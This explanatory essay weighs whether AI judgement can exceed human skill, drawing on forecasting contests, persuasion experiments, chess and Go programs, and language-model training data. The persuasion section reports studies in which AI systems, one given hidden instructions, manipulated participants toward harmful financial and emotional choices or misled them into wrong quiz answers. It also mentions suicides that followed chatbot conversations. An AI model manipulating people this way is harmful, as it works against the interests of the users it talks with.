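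In principle, Deutsch may be right that people can understand anything that can be explained, particularly if they can one day add hardware to their brains. But a supervisor today has an ordinary brain and a few decades of work ahead. Copying the machine's steps could take 35 careers for one answer, and a career of extra search could let the supervisor look four half-moves further ahead. If closing a gap with time alone would take that long, it still makes sense to call it a gap in judgement. Learning the machine's explanation could be much quicker, and there is some evidence that people can learn from machines, but someone who does this closes the gap by acquiring better judgement.

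## The case that most real tasks leave little room above human skill

If people already do most jobs nearly as well as they can be done, a machine with better judgement than any person would do them only slightly better. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made a similar argument in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and they doubt that it will far surpass human ability except in a few areas such as chess.

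### Power, tools and three kinds of limit

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether intelligence is the right thing to compare. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes in its reply, they write that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. They think AI's effects depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". On this view, people today have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better technology.

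If people get their power from tools, a fair contest should let them use tools, including AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their essay, objects that this is true almost by definition, because every improvement in AI also improves the team of person and AI. It offers chess as a warning. For two decades after losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov argued that a person and a computer playing together could beat the strongest computer alone, but according to the critique, the human partner had been useless since about 2013.

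Comparing AI with people who use it makes sense if the question is who will hold power. It is less helpful for finding out who has better judgement, since someone who copies a game-playing program's moves will play as well as the program without understanding them. In their specific predictions, Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by comparing AI with people who have only "simple automated tools".

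Narayanan's thesis, in slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, is that "most tasks aren't like chess". The slides divide the limits on human ability into computational, intrinsic and knowledge limits, and give an example of each. Chess players face a computational limit. The rules contain everything they need to find the best move, but they cannot work through enough positions. Writers face an intrinsic limit, presumably because once an essay is clear, accurate and suited to its readers, no amount of computing could improve it much. Medical researchers face a knowledge limit, because nobody can work out whether a drug is safe without trying it on patients.

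Unlike an intrinsic limit, which would hold for any mind, a knowledge limit mainly slows everyone down. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of practice on real roads safe. They expect research on drugs and economic policy to be slow for similar reasons. This is a good argument that progress will be slow, but not that it will stop at human skill. Two laboratories can draw different conclusions from the same trial results, and the one with better judgement may also choose a better trial to run next.

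Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' dominance in chess to speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. *AI is not normal technology* offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample. Accuracy had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, reached about 90%. Earlier research teams already used computers, so it is hard to attribute the jump to faster calculation alone. The task does resemble chess in that it has definite right answers and researchers had many solved examples to train on.

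Nobody has a list of all real tasks, so a claim about most of them is hard to test. But Narayanan and Kapoor name two areas where they think human performance is already close to the limit that chance sets. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

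### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project answers the point about scales with a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though size is also hard to define. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and people could argue over whether to compare height, weight or volume. In the same way, Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, even if there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein. Anyone who ignored the difference between Mozart and the shrew would make poor predictions about both.

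This reply shows that a vague scale can still support a clear comparison when the gap is wide enough, but not that the gap between AI and people will become that wide. If a system is better than people at some things and worse at others, the comparison still depends on which ability one measures, as the group accepts.

The group agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason to place the limit at human level. Besides arguing that record holders keep losing their records, it points to the history of forecasting. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to measure how accurate political predictions were, and he eventually identified a small number of "superforecasters" who did much better than others. Later, forecasting websites found better ways to combine many people's predictions. The group says that someone looking for the limit would have pointed to professional pundits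 in 1980 and to individual superforecasters in 2010. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that the remaining room for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much".

Like other broken records, these show that people have underestimated the best possible performance, but not how much improvement remains. Estimating that requires separating a forecaster's mistakes from bad luck.

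### How much error is unavoidable?

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster says f. The score will be (1 − f)² with probability p, and f² with probability 1 − p. On average, this comes to

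expected score = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can shrink the last term to zero by saying exactly p, but p(1 − p) remains.

In a long series of elections where the governing party wins 70% of the time, a forecaster who knows this rate and says 70% every time will score 0.21 on average. One who always says 60% will score 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. If forecasting were always like this, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right, and the best possible analyst could hardly improve on a fairly careless one.

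However, 0.21 is the floor only for people who cannot tell the elections apart. Suppose a better analyst notices that the opposition is divided in some elections, which make up half the total, and that the governing party wins 90% of those but only 50% of the others. The floors for the two groups are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which average 0.17. Noticing this difference improves the score by 0.04, four times as much as correcting a forecast from 60% to 70%. In general, sorting questions into groups lowers the floor by the variance of the groups' probabilities, here 0.2² = 0.04. An even better analyst might find another useful distinction and lower the floor again.

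If the analyst found the split in newspapers that everyone had read, the advantage was in analysis. The irreducible error for those newspapers was at most 0.17, and the people who scored 0.21 had not reached it. If the analyst needed a private poll to find the split, the advantage came from the information, and other people could have used the same poll. Either way, the best human forecaster's score is only an upper bound on the irreducible error.

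A better way to test whether human skill is close to the limit is to compare very different methods. If a crowd of experts does barely better than a simple formula, both may already predict most of what can be predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* discusses a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote. The study found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film takings.

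The blog's author, Scott Alexander, who also worked on the AI Futures Project's reply, objects that football leagues try to make their games unpredictable, for example by capping teams' spending on players. In the football data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than guessing 50% every time. On Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions range from wars to company results, professional forecasters beat the 50% guess by 0.13, about three times the improvement that the football results would suggest was possible.

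Reeves and his co-authors addressed this objection by looking separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. In those games, the best market's typical error was 13.0 points, still only slightly lower than the 13.5 points of a model that used the teams' past records. So evenly matched teams do not fully explain the result. But a lower limit on error found in football can't be assumed to apply to elections.

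Alexander then guesses how good AI forecasters could become, on a scale where the average person scores 0, professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. If AI improved on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it improved on them by as much as Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, improved on ordinary professionals, it would reach 65. He gets his highest estimate, 85, by assuming that top forecasters are as far from perfection as top chess players, whom programs can now beat despite a handicap of more than two pawns.

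Those scores translate into modest gains. Alexander estimates that when a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens, the three imagined systems would, on average, have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. Alexander admits that these calculations are rough and that AI helped with some of them. Alexander also gives about 70% odds that AI will end up far ahead of the best people. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a system could be clearly the best forecaster in the world, as the AI Futures Project expects, and still leave most of the uncertainty about an election.

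### Forecasting results

Metaculus has compared people with AI directly since 2024. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as a large field of AI programs, or bots, which cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on other questions. It then scores the bot team by comparing the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score about −20 if they gave the right answer 50% and the professionals gave it 61%.

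Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average scores:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935), whereas the professionals had been clearly ahead about a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, but nine had done so in the spring. Metaculus found in its spring analysis that the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

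Bots have also won an open contest, the Metaculus Cup. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first win for an AI. The best AI had come third in the spring cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the company behind the third-placed bot, describes a change of mind that summer. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thought they were close.

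ForecastBench, another test, shows a similar trend. In October 2025 its best language model did worse than superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute, which runs the test, had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It warned that this estimate grows less reliable with time.

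Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current market price along with the question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters with that price. Of those who had answered enough questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. A program that copied the price would have outscored nearly all of them. A tie between a system and superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence that the system's own judgement is as good as theirs.

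Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. Parity is compatible with that prediction but does not yet settle it. If people are already near the limit, AI should catch up and then plateau. But a system that will end up far ahead also has to reach parity first, and 2026 may be when it did. The bots' improvement between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784), and two seasons are too few to show a plateau. If the bots were well ahead by the end of 2027, that would be evidence against the prediction.

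The tests also match the prediction only loosely. Geopolitics and elections are only two of the 17 categories in the Metaculus tournament, which also includes questions on topics such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries. The cup ranks entrants individually, while Narayanan and Kapoor had teams particularly in mind. The Metaculus comparison does use a team of professionals, but it combines their separate forecasts, which may be less effective than having them work together.

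Even a clear win for the bots would not show that they had better judgement. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several news and web searches in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. If it beat a professional because it had read fifty times as many articles, that would be an advantage in speed. A better test of analysis would be to give both the same articles and compare the accuracy of their forecasts.

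### Persuasion results

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The task was easier than getting people to act against their interests, but the AI faced much stronger human competitors than in most earlier studies. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the results in percentage points, with the human persuaders' effect measured against the control group.

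| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards the debaters made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none exceeded the AI's average.

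These results count against the general claim that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. However, the AI seems to have won through speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

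So at a human pace, the AI argued about as well as coached champions. The comparison was not exact, because conversations with the slowed AI lasted 6.4 turns on average and those with the coached debaters lasted 4.7. The rules may also have held the debaters back, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while the other person was writing. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably want to see the debaters try again with a very simple tool, a file of ready-made answers.

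At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This is a weak test of whether AI can talk people into harming themselves, because participants could lose at most £1 and people who give to charity usually think it worthwhile.

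Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, came closer. They paid participants for right answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, discussed the questions with them in a live chat and tried to steer them to the wrong answer on about half. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. Participants knew their partner might be an AI and might give unhelpful advice.

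When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, participants chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human, a difference of 10.3 points (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 14.8). Some participants would have got those questions wrong anyway, but that applies equally to both groups. When the persuader argued for the right answer, Claude led by only 3.5 points, 88.6% to 85.1%. The human score left little room for improvement, so this part of the experiment looks like the situation Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Claude's influence also declined during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not.

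Whether this tests their prediction depends on what they mean by acting against self-interest. The participants who followed Claude to a wrong answer lost money, but like a swindler's victims, they were trying to earn it and thought they had chosen correctly. The quiz did not test whether people can be persuaded to make a choice they know is bad for them. The human persuaders were also untrained. They were online participants with a financial incentive, much closer to the random workers in Hackenburg and colleagues' table than to the debaters.

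Sabour, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, looked at harmful choices more directly. In a randomized trial with 233 people, some talked through financial and emotional decisions with a neutral AI and others with one that had hidden instructions to manipulate them. In the financial decisions, 62.3% of those with the manipulative AI shifted towards harmful options, compared with 35.8% with the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. These effects are large, but the trial included no human manipulators, so it cannot show whether AI is better at manipulation than people are.

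*AI is not normal technology* also cites suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These are extreme examples of people acting against their own interests, but individual cases do not establish how much the chatbot contributed, or whether a human in its place would have had less influence.

No trial has yet tested the whole prediction by having trained people and an AI compete to get someone to do something seriously bad for them. Researchers could not ethically run one with high stakes, but they could repeat the quiz with the champion debaters as persuaders and a larger sum to lose, and hold the AI to the debaters' pace in some of the conversations. If the AI still misled more people at that pace, neither Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction nor typing speed could easily explain its advantage.

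## Board games: how much strength comes from search and how much from judgement

Board games make it easier to tell whether an AI judged better or just did more in the time, which tests of forecasting and persuasion rarely reveal. Researchers can count the positions a program examines, limit the number, or turn off the search so that the program chooses moves by evaluation alone. The rules also make clear who has won.

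### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue relied mainly on search when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Three of its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. It scored them much as Samuel's checkers program had, by adding up weighted features. It used about 8,000 features, compared with 16 in Samuel's program, and its builders set most of the features and weights by hand.

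AlphaZero replaced the hand-built score with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported that it examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, a conventional chess program, examined about 60 million. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. Since Stockfish searched a thousand times as many positions a second, AlphaZero must have chosen better positions to examine or judged them better, and either would be an advantage in analysis.

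AlphaZero was not doing less arithmetic, though. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) put one evaluation by AlphaZero's network at 1.77 billion operations, which comes to about 106 trillion operations a second at 60,000 positions a second. Someone who counts every multiplication as a step could still call this speed, but people don't usually call a chess player faster for spending ten minutes understanding one position while a rival glances at a thousand.

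### How AlphaZero's network and search train each other

AlphaZero started with random weights and no human games. For any position, its network produces a probability for each legal move and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The search makes many passes through the possible continuations. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest score, which Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, write in roughly this form:

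score of a move = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of passes that have tried it, N is the number that have tried any move from the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high P that few passes have tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the result into Q for each move on the path.

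Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. After 100 passes the search has tried A 90 times, with an average value of 0.50, and B ten times, with an average of 0.55. If c is 1, the scores are

A: 0.50 + 0.9 × 10 / 91 ≈ 0.60

B: 0.55 + 0.1 × 10 / 11 ≈ 0.64

so the next pass tries B. If the averages stay the same, B will have had about 45% of the passes by the time the search has made 800.

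AlphaZero then plays a move, usually one that the search tried often, and repeats the process until the game ends. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of passes that each move received, so B would rise from 10% towards 45%, and moves its values towards the actual result. The improved network guides the next searches, which produce better targets for further training. Samuel's Alpha had learned from its own look-ahead in a similar way.

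This makes it hard to credit search or judgement alone, because the network learns its judgement from searches, and the searches are good only because the network guides them.

### What search adds to a network

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had a rating of 3,739, so in 2017 the network still needed search to play at that level. These ratings don't show what share of the program's strength came from judgement, because an Elo rating of zero has no special meaning and the same search would have played terribly if guided by a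 random network.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search during play. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. For each tenfold increase in the computing used for training, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during play to be equally strong.

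These results are now history, and the networks have improved a great deal since. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Each played in three versions. One chose the move with the highest probability, one chose the move that led to the position with the best value, and one ran a search of 400 passes. The ratings were:

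| Program | Probabilities only | Values only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Adding search to the values-only versions raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440. Replacing AlphaZero's network with Leela's added 426 points without search and 388 with it. In this tournament, a few years of progress in judgement therefore added nearly as much strength as a 400-pass search, and the values-only version of Leela came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search. The comparison is rough, because a longer search would have added more and the values-only versions do look one half-move ahead.

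Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, also tested what a better network adds. They designed one around the geometry of the chessboard and compared it with an older Leela network of about the same size. When each program evaluated the position once and played the most probable move, the new network was 278 points stronger. In the full program, with search, it added over 100 points at all three time limits tested. For comparison, 14 months of work on Stockfish had added about 46. The smaller gain with search fits Samuel's observation that the quality of the scoring matters less when a program looks further ahead. Some of the gain with search may have come from speed, since the new network needs about 40% less arithmetic per evaluation and the program could have examined more positions in the same time.

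### Chess with the search switched off

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play without searching. They took ten million human games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish score every legal move in each position, at a twentieth of a second per move, which produced 15.3 billion move values. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these values. To choose a move, the program has the network score each legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's replies.

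This program reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Its rating in the tournament against other programs was 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference. People tend to resign lost positions, so the program doesn't have to finish those games. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may be on different scales. Programs may also be better than people at punishing its occasional tactical mistakes.

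When the program was winning easily, it sometimes switched between several winning plans without completing any of them. To prevent this, if its five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, it played the move Stockfish rated highest. The version that reached 2,895 therefore used some search, though only in positions that were already won.

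Ruoss and colleagues called the result grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues, writing in August 2026, say "master" instead. Online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and almost all the evidence from games against people comes from online blitz. Miłosz and colleagues found only one other record, a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2,100. Nobody had tested one of these networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments, where human players can search much more.

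The blitz results are still some evidence of the network's judgement. Its human opponents could look a few moves ahead, even in a hurry, and the network could not. To compete with strong players, it had to evaluate positions better than they did in the time they had. This does not show that it would evaluate positions better than a grandmaster who had half an hour to think.

By 2026 a network could play more strongly with a single evaluation per move. The one that Monroe and colleagues tested was rated 2,374, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same scale, and it used about one fifty-sixth of the arithmetic. Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the public version of this network. In one experiment they trained it on the solutions to chess puzzles, excluding the puzzles reserved for testing. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8% on 100,000 test puzzles and from 60%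 to 68% on a set of hard puzzles, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

Miłosz and colleagues attribute the fall to the choice of positions. The puzzles came from other people's games, while the network's own games led to positions its training had not covered. A puzzle solver also knows there is a strong move to find, but many ordinary positions don't have one, and looking for it may do harm. In another of their experiments, a badly tuned version still solved 83% of a smaller set of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original. Someone who tested only the puzzles would have badly overestimated how well either version judged a whole game.

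### Does the network only store earlier searches?

A sceptic can object that a network that plays without search still depends on search done earlier. Stockfish searched to produce each of the 15.3 billion values that Ruoss and colleagues used to train it, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. On this view, the network's judgement is just the result of fast computation done in advance, and the programs with no search support the claim that every gap is due to speed and memory.

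However, the network must have found regularities in Stockfish's results that also hold in new positions, because it can't simply be looking up answers. It has about one weight for every 57 move values, and almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. The network solved about 95% of the puzzles in Ruoss and colleagues' test set, though only 1.33% of those puzzles began from a position in the training data.

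Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how far such regularities extend. They trained a network of the same size on data that excluded certain kinds of position, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. In positions of those kinds, the network still chose a legal move at least 97% of the time. It also chose a legal move 99.4% of the time in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start.

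Its strategy transferred less well. In ordinary chess it came third in a tournament with five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, but in Chess960, which shuffles the starting back rank, it came fifth. It came last in a similar tournament of Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. A table of stored answers would have failed at all of this, but a player who fully understood chess would probably have done better at Chess960.

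The network may also be doing a kind of search itself. Miłosz and colleagues cite studies that found signs of look-ahead in the calculations between layers of Leela's networks. In some puzzles, the middle layers favoured the winning move before the last layers replaced it with a safer one. If so, evaluation and search are less distinct than they look from outside, though a 15-layer network has little room to follow long continuations.

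The sceptic is right that these networks' judgement has so far come mostly from imitating searches. Miłosz and colleagues also trained their network on its own games without any search, and after 2,000 steps the best version had gained only about 17 points. The training mostly promoted moves that the network had already ranked second or third. In 390 positions from the test puzzles, the original network had played a wrong move and given the right one less than a 5% chance, and the two versions they examined in detail corrected none of them. Longer training might do better.

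A network that imitates one fixed searcher is also unlikely to surpass it by much. Stockfish was rated 2,711 under the time limit Ruoss and colleagues used to produce their data, over 400 points above the network trained on that data. AlphaZero's method is not limited in this way, because each improved network makes the next search better.

Monroe and Chalmers give an example of judgement that a much larger search could not match. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela had a lost position but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. Without any search, their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as an easy win for itself. For over 100 moves, its score stayed at a level that normally means a winning chance above 99%.

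In another game, Leela trapped a white rook by advancing a pawn. The network gave this move a probability of 37%, the highest of any move, while Stockfish did not detect that it was in trouble until several moves later, despite searching hundreds of millions of positions. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn that made the trap possible, the move's probability fell below 5%. The network was apparently responding to the trap and not just to a familiar-looking position. The network's designers selected both games, so they don't show how often this happens.

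The fortress counts against the idea that judgement only stores the results of fast search. The network learned from games in which the program examined about 600 positions per move, many millions of times fewer than Stockfish examined when analysing the fortress. But training on the shallow searches and final results of 500 million such games produced an evaluation that was more accurate, at least in this position, than Stockfish's extremely deep search.

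So the distinction between speed and judgement still holds, but it depends on when the computing happens. Fast hardware is a reasonable explanation for why the network became so good. But someone checking one of its moves may not be able to recover what it learned from millions of other positions just by searching longer from that one. Human experts have the same kind of advantage over beginners, and people usually call it judgement even though it took years of practice to acquire.

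### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spot

The clearest sign that a program can judge better than people comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses the AlphaZero method. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) estimates that it needs 64 search passes per move to reach superhuman play. Kasparov could supposedly evaluate three chess moves a second, and at that rate a person could examine 64 positions in about 21 seconds. If the estimate is roughly right, KataGo can outplay the best professionals while examining no more positions than they could.

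Its strength without search is less clear. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the network alone as competitive with top professionals in one passage, and as comparable to one of the top 100 European players in another.

A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how far ahead KataGo is with more time. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started with a two-stone handicap, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. Shin lost the first game heavily. He won the second by 4.5 points after choosing an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo fewer chances to catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points and took the match 2–1, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강,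 2026). Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but under these conditions KataGo's lead over the best human seems to have been roughly two stones.

Much weaker players can beat KataGo without a head start. Wang and colleagues trained a program only to defeat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing that had gone into training KataGo. The program could see which moves KataGo's network would choose in any position, but not the network's weights. It won over 97% of games against KataGo, even when KataGo had enough search to be superhuman, but it lost to human amateurs.

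The attacking program wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses the whole ring at once. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the method also worked against several other superhuman Go programs.

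More search helped KataGo, but the attacking program still won 72% of games when KataGo made ten million passes per move, down from 97% at about 4,000. Search can correct a wrong evaluation if it reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly. If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position along the way, even millions of passes may mostly repeat the same error.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others. In one, they alternated nine rounds of training between an attacker and a defender. In the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer, the type of network used in language models, in case the older type was to blame. Each repaired program did well against the original attack, but they could train new attackers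 to beat it:

| Repair | Defender's passes per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make some attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 search passes, though the one that won 42% remained effective against much more search. Most of the new attackers still used rings, with slight changes to their size or to the stones inside. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against. The attacker in the table's first row used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason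 and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method is the cause. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side tends to build a ring or learns to defend against one. Human beginners can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo practised on many examples without learning a general rule, so it made a mistake that an amateur would avoid, despite its far better judgement in ordinary games.

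## Learning: do machines get more from experience than people do?

A beginner at Go needs far less practice than KataGo to learn the defence against the ring attack. Yet KataGo is by far the stronger player, having played many more games than a person could in a lifetime. Which of them learns better depends on whether we measure the practice needed or the strength reached.

Learners can differ in how much they get from each example, how quickly they adapt to a new setting, and how easily they share what they learn. A nurse, for example, learns from each lecture and patient over years of training. When she moves to a new ward, she needs some shifts to pick up its routines, and when she discovers that a monitor gives false alarms, it takes time for the other nurses to find out. A learner could be poor at one of these and excellent at another. AI systems seem to get much less than people do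 from each training example, but they can share what they learn far more easily. In 2026 the best of them also began to master unfamiliar computer games in fewer moves than people typically need.

### How much each word teaches

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Researchers often compare people and machines on language, because words are easy to count.

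The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest in training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears two to seven million words a year. That comes to between 24 and 84 million by the age of 12. Developers measure training text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, or roughly 11 and 27 trillion words. Allowing the child a generous 100 million words, the ratios are

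11 trillion / 100 million = 110,000

27 trillion / 100 million = 270,000

Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 300,000 years to get through Qwen3's training text.

This doesn't mean that a child learns 100,000 times more from each word. A trained model can write software and answer questions about tax law in dozens of languages, which no 12-year-old can do. A child also learns from much more than words. She sees the dog when someone says "dog" and can ask what it eats. The last trillion words probably teach a model less than the first trillion, so it may reach a 12-year-old's command of grammar long before its training ends.

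The BabyLM contest makes the comparison fairer by limiting entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. In 2023 the winning design did better on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words, so ordinary training must waste a lot of text. In 2024 the entries that used more computing generally did better on the same amount of text. A machine's speed can therefore help it learn more from limited text, for instance by letting it go over the same sentences many times.

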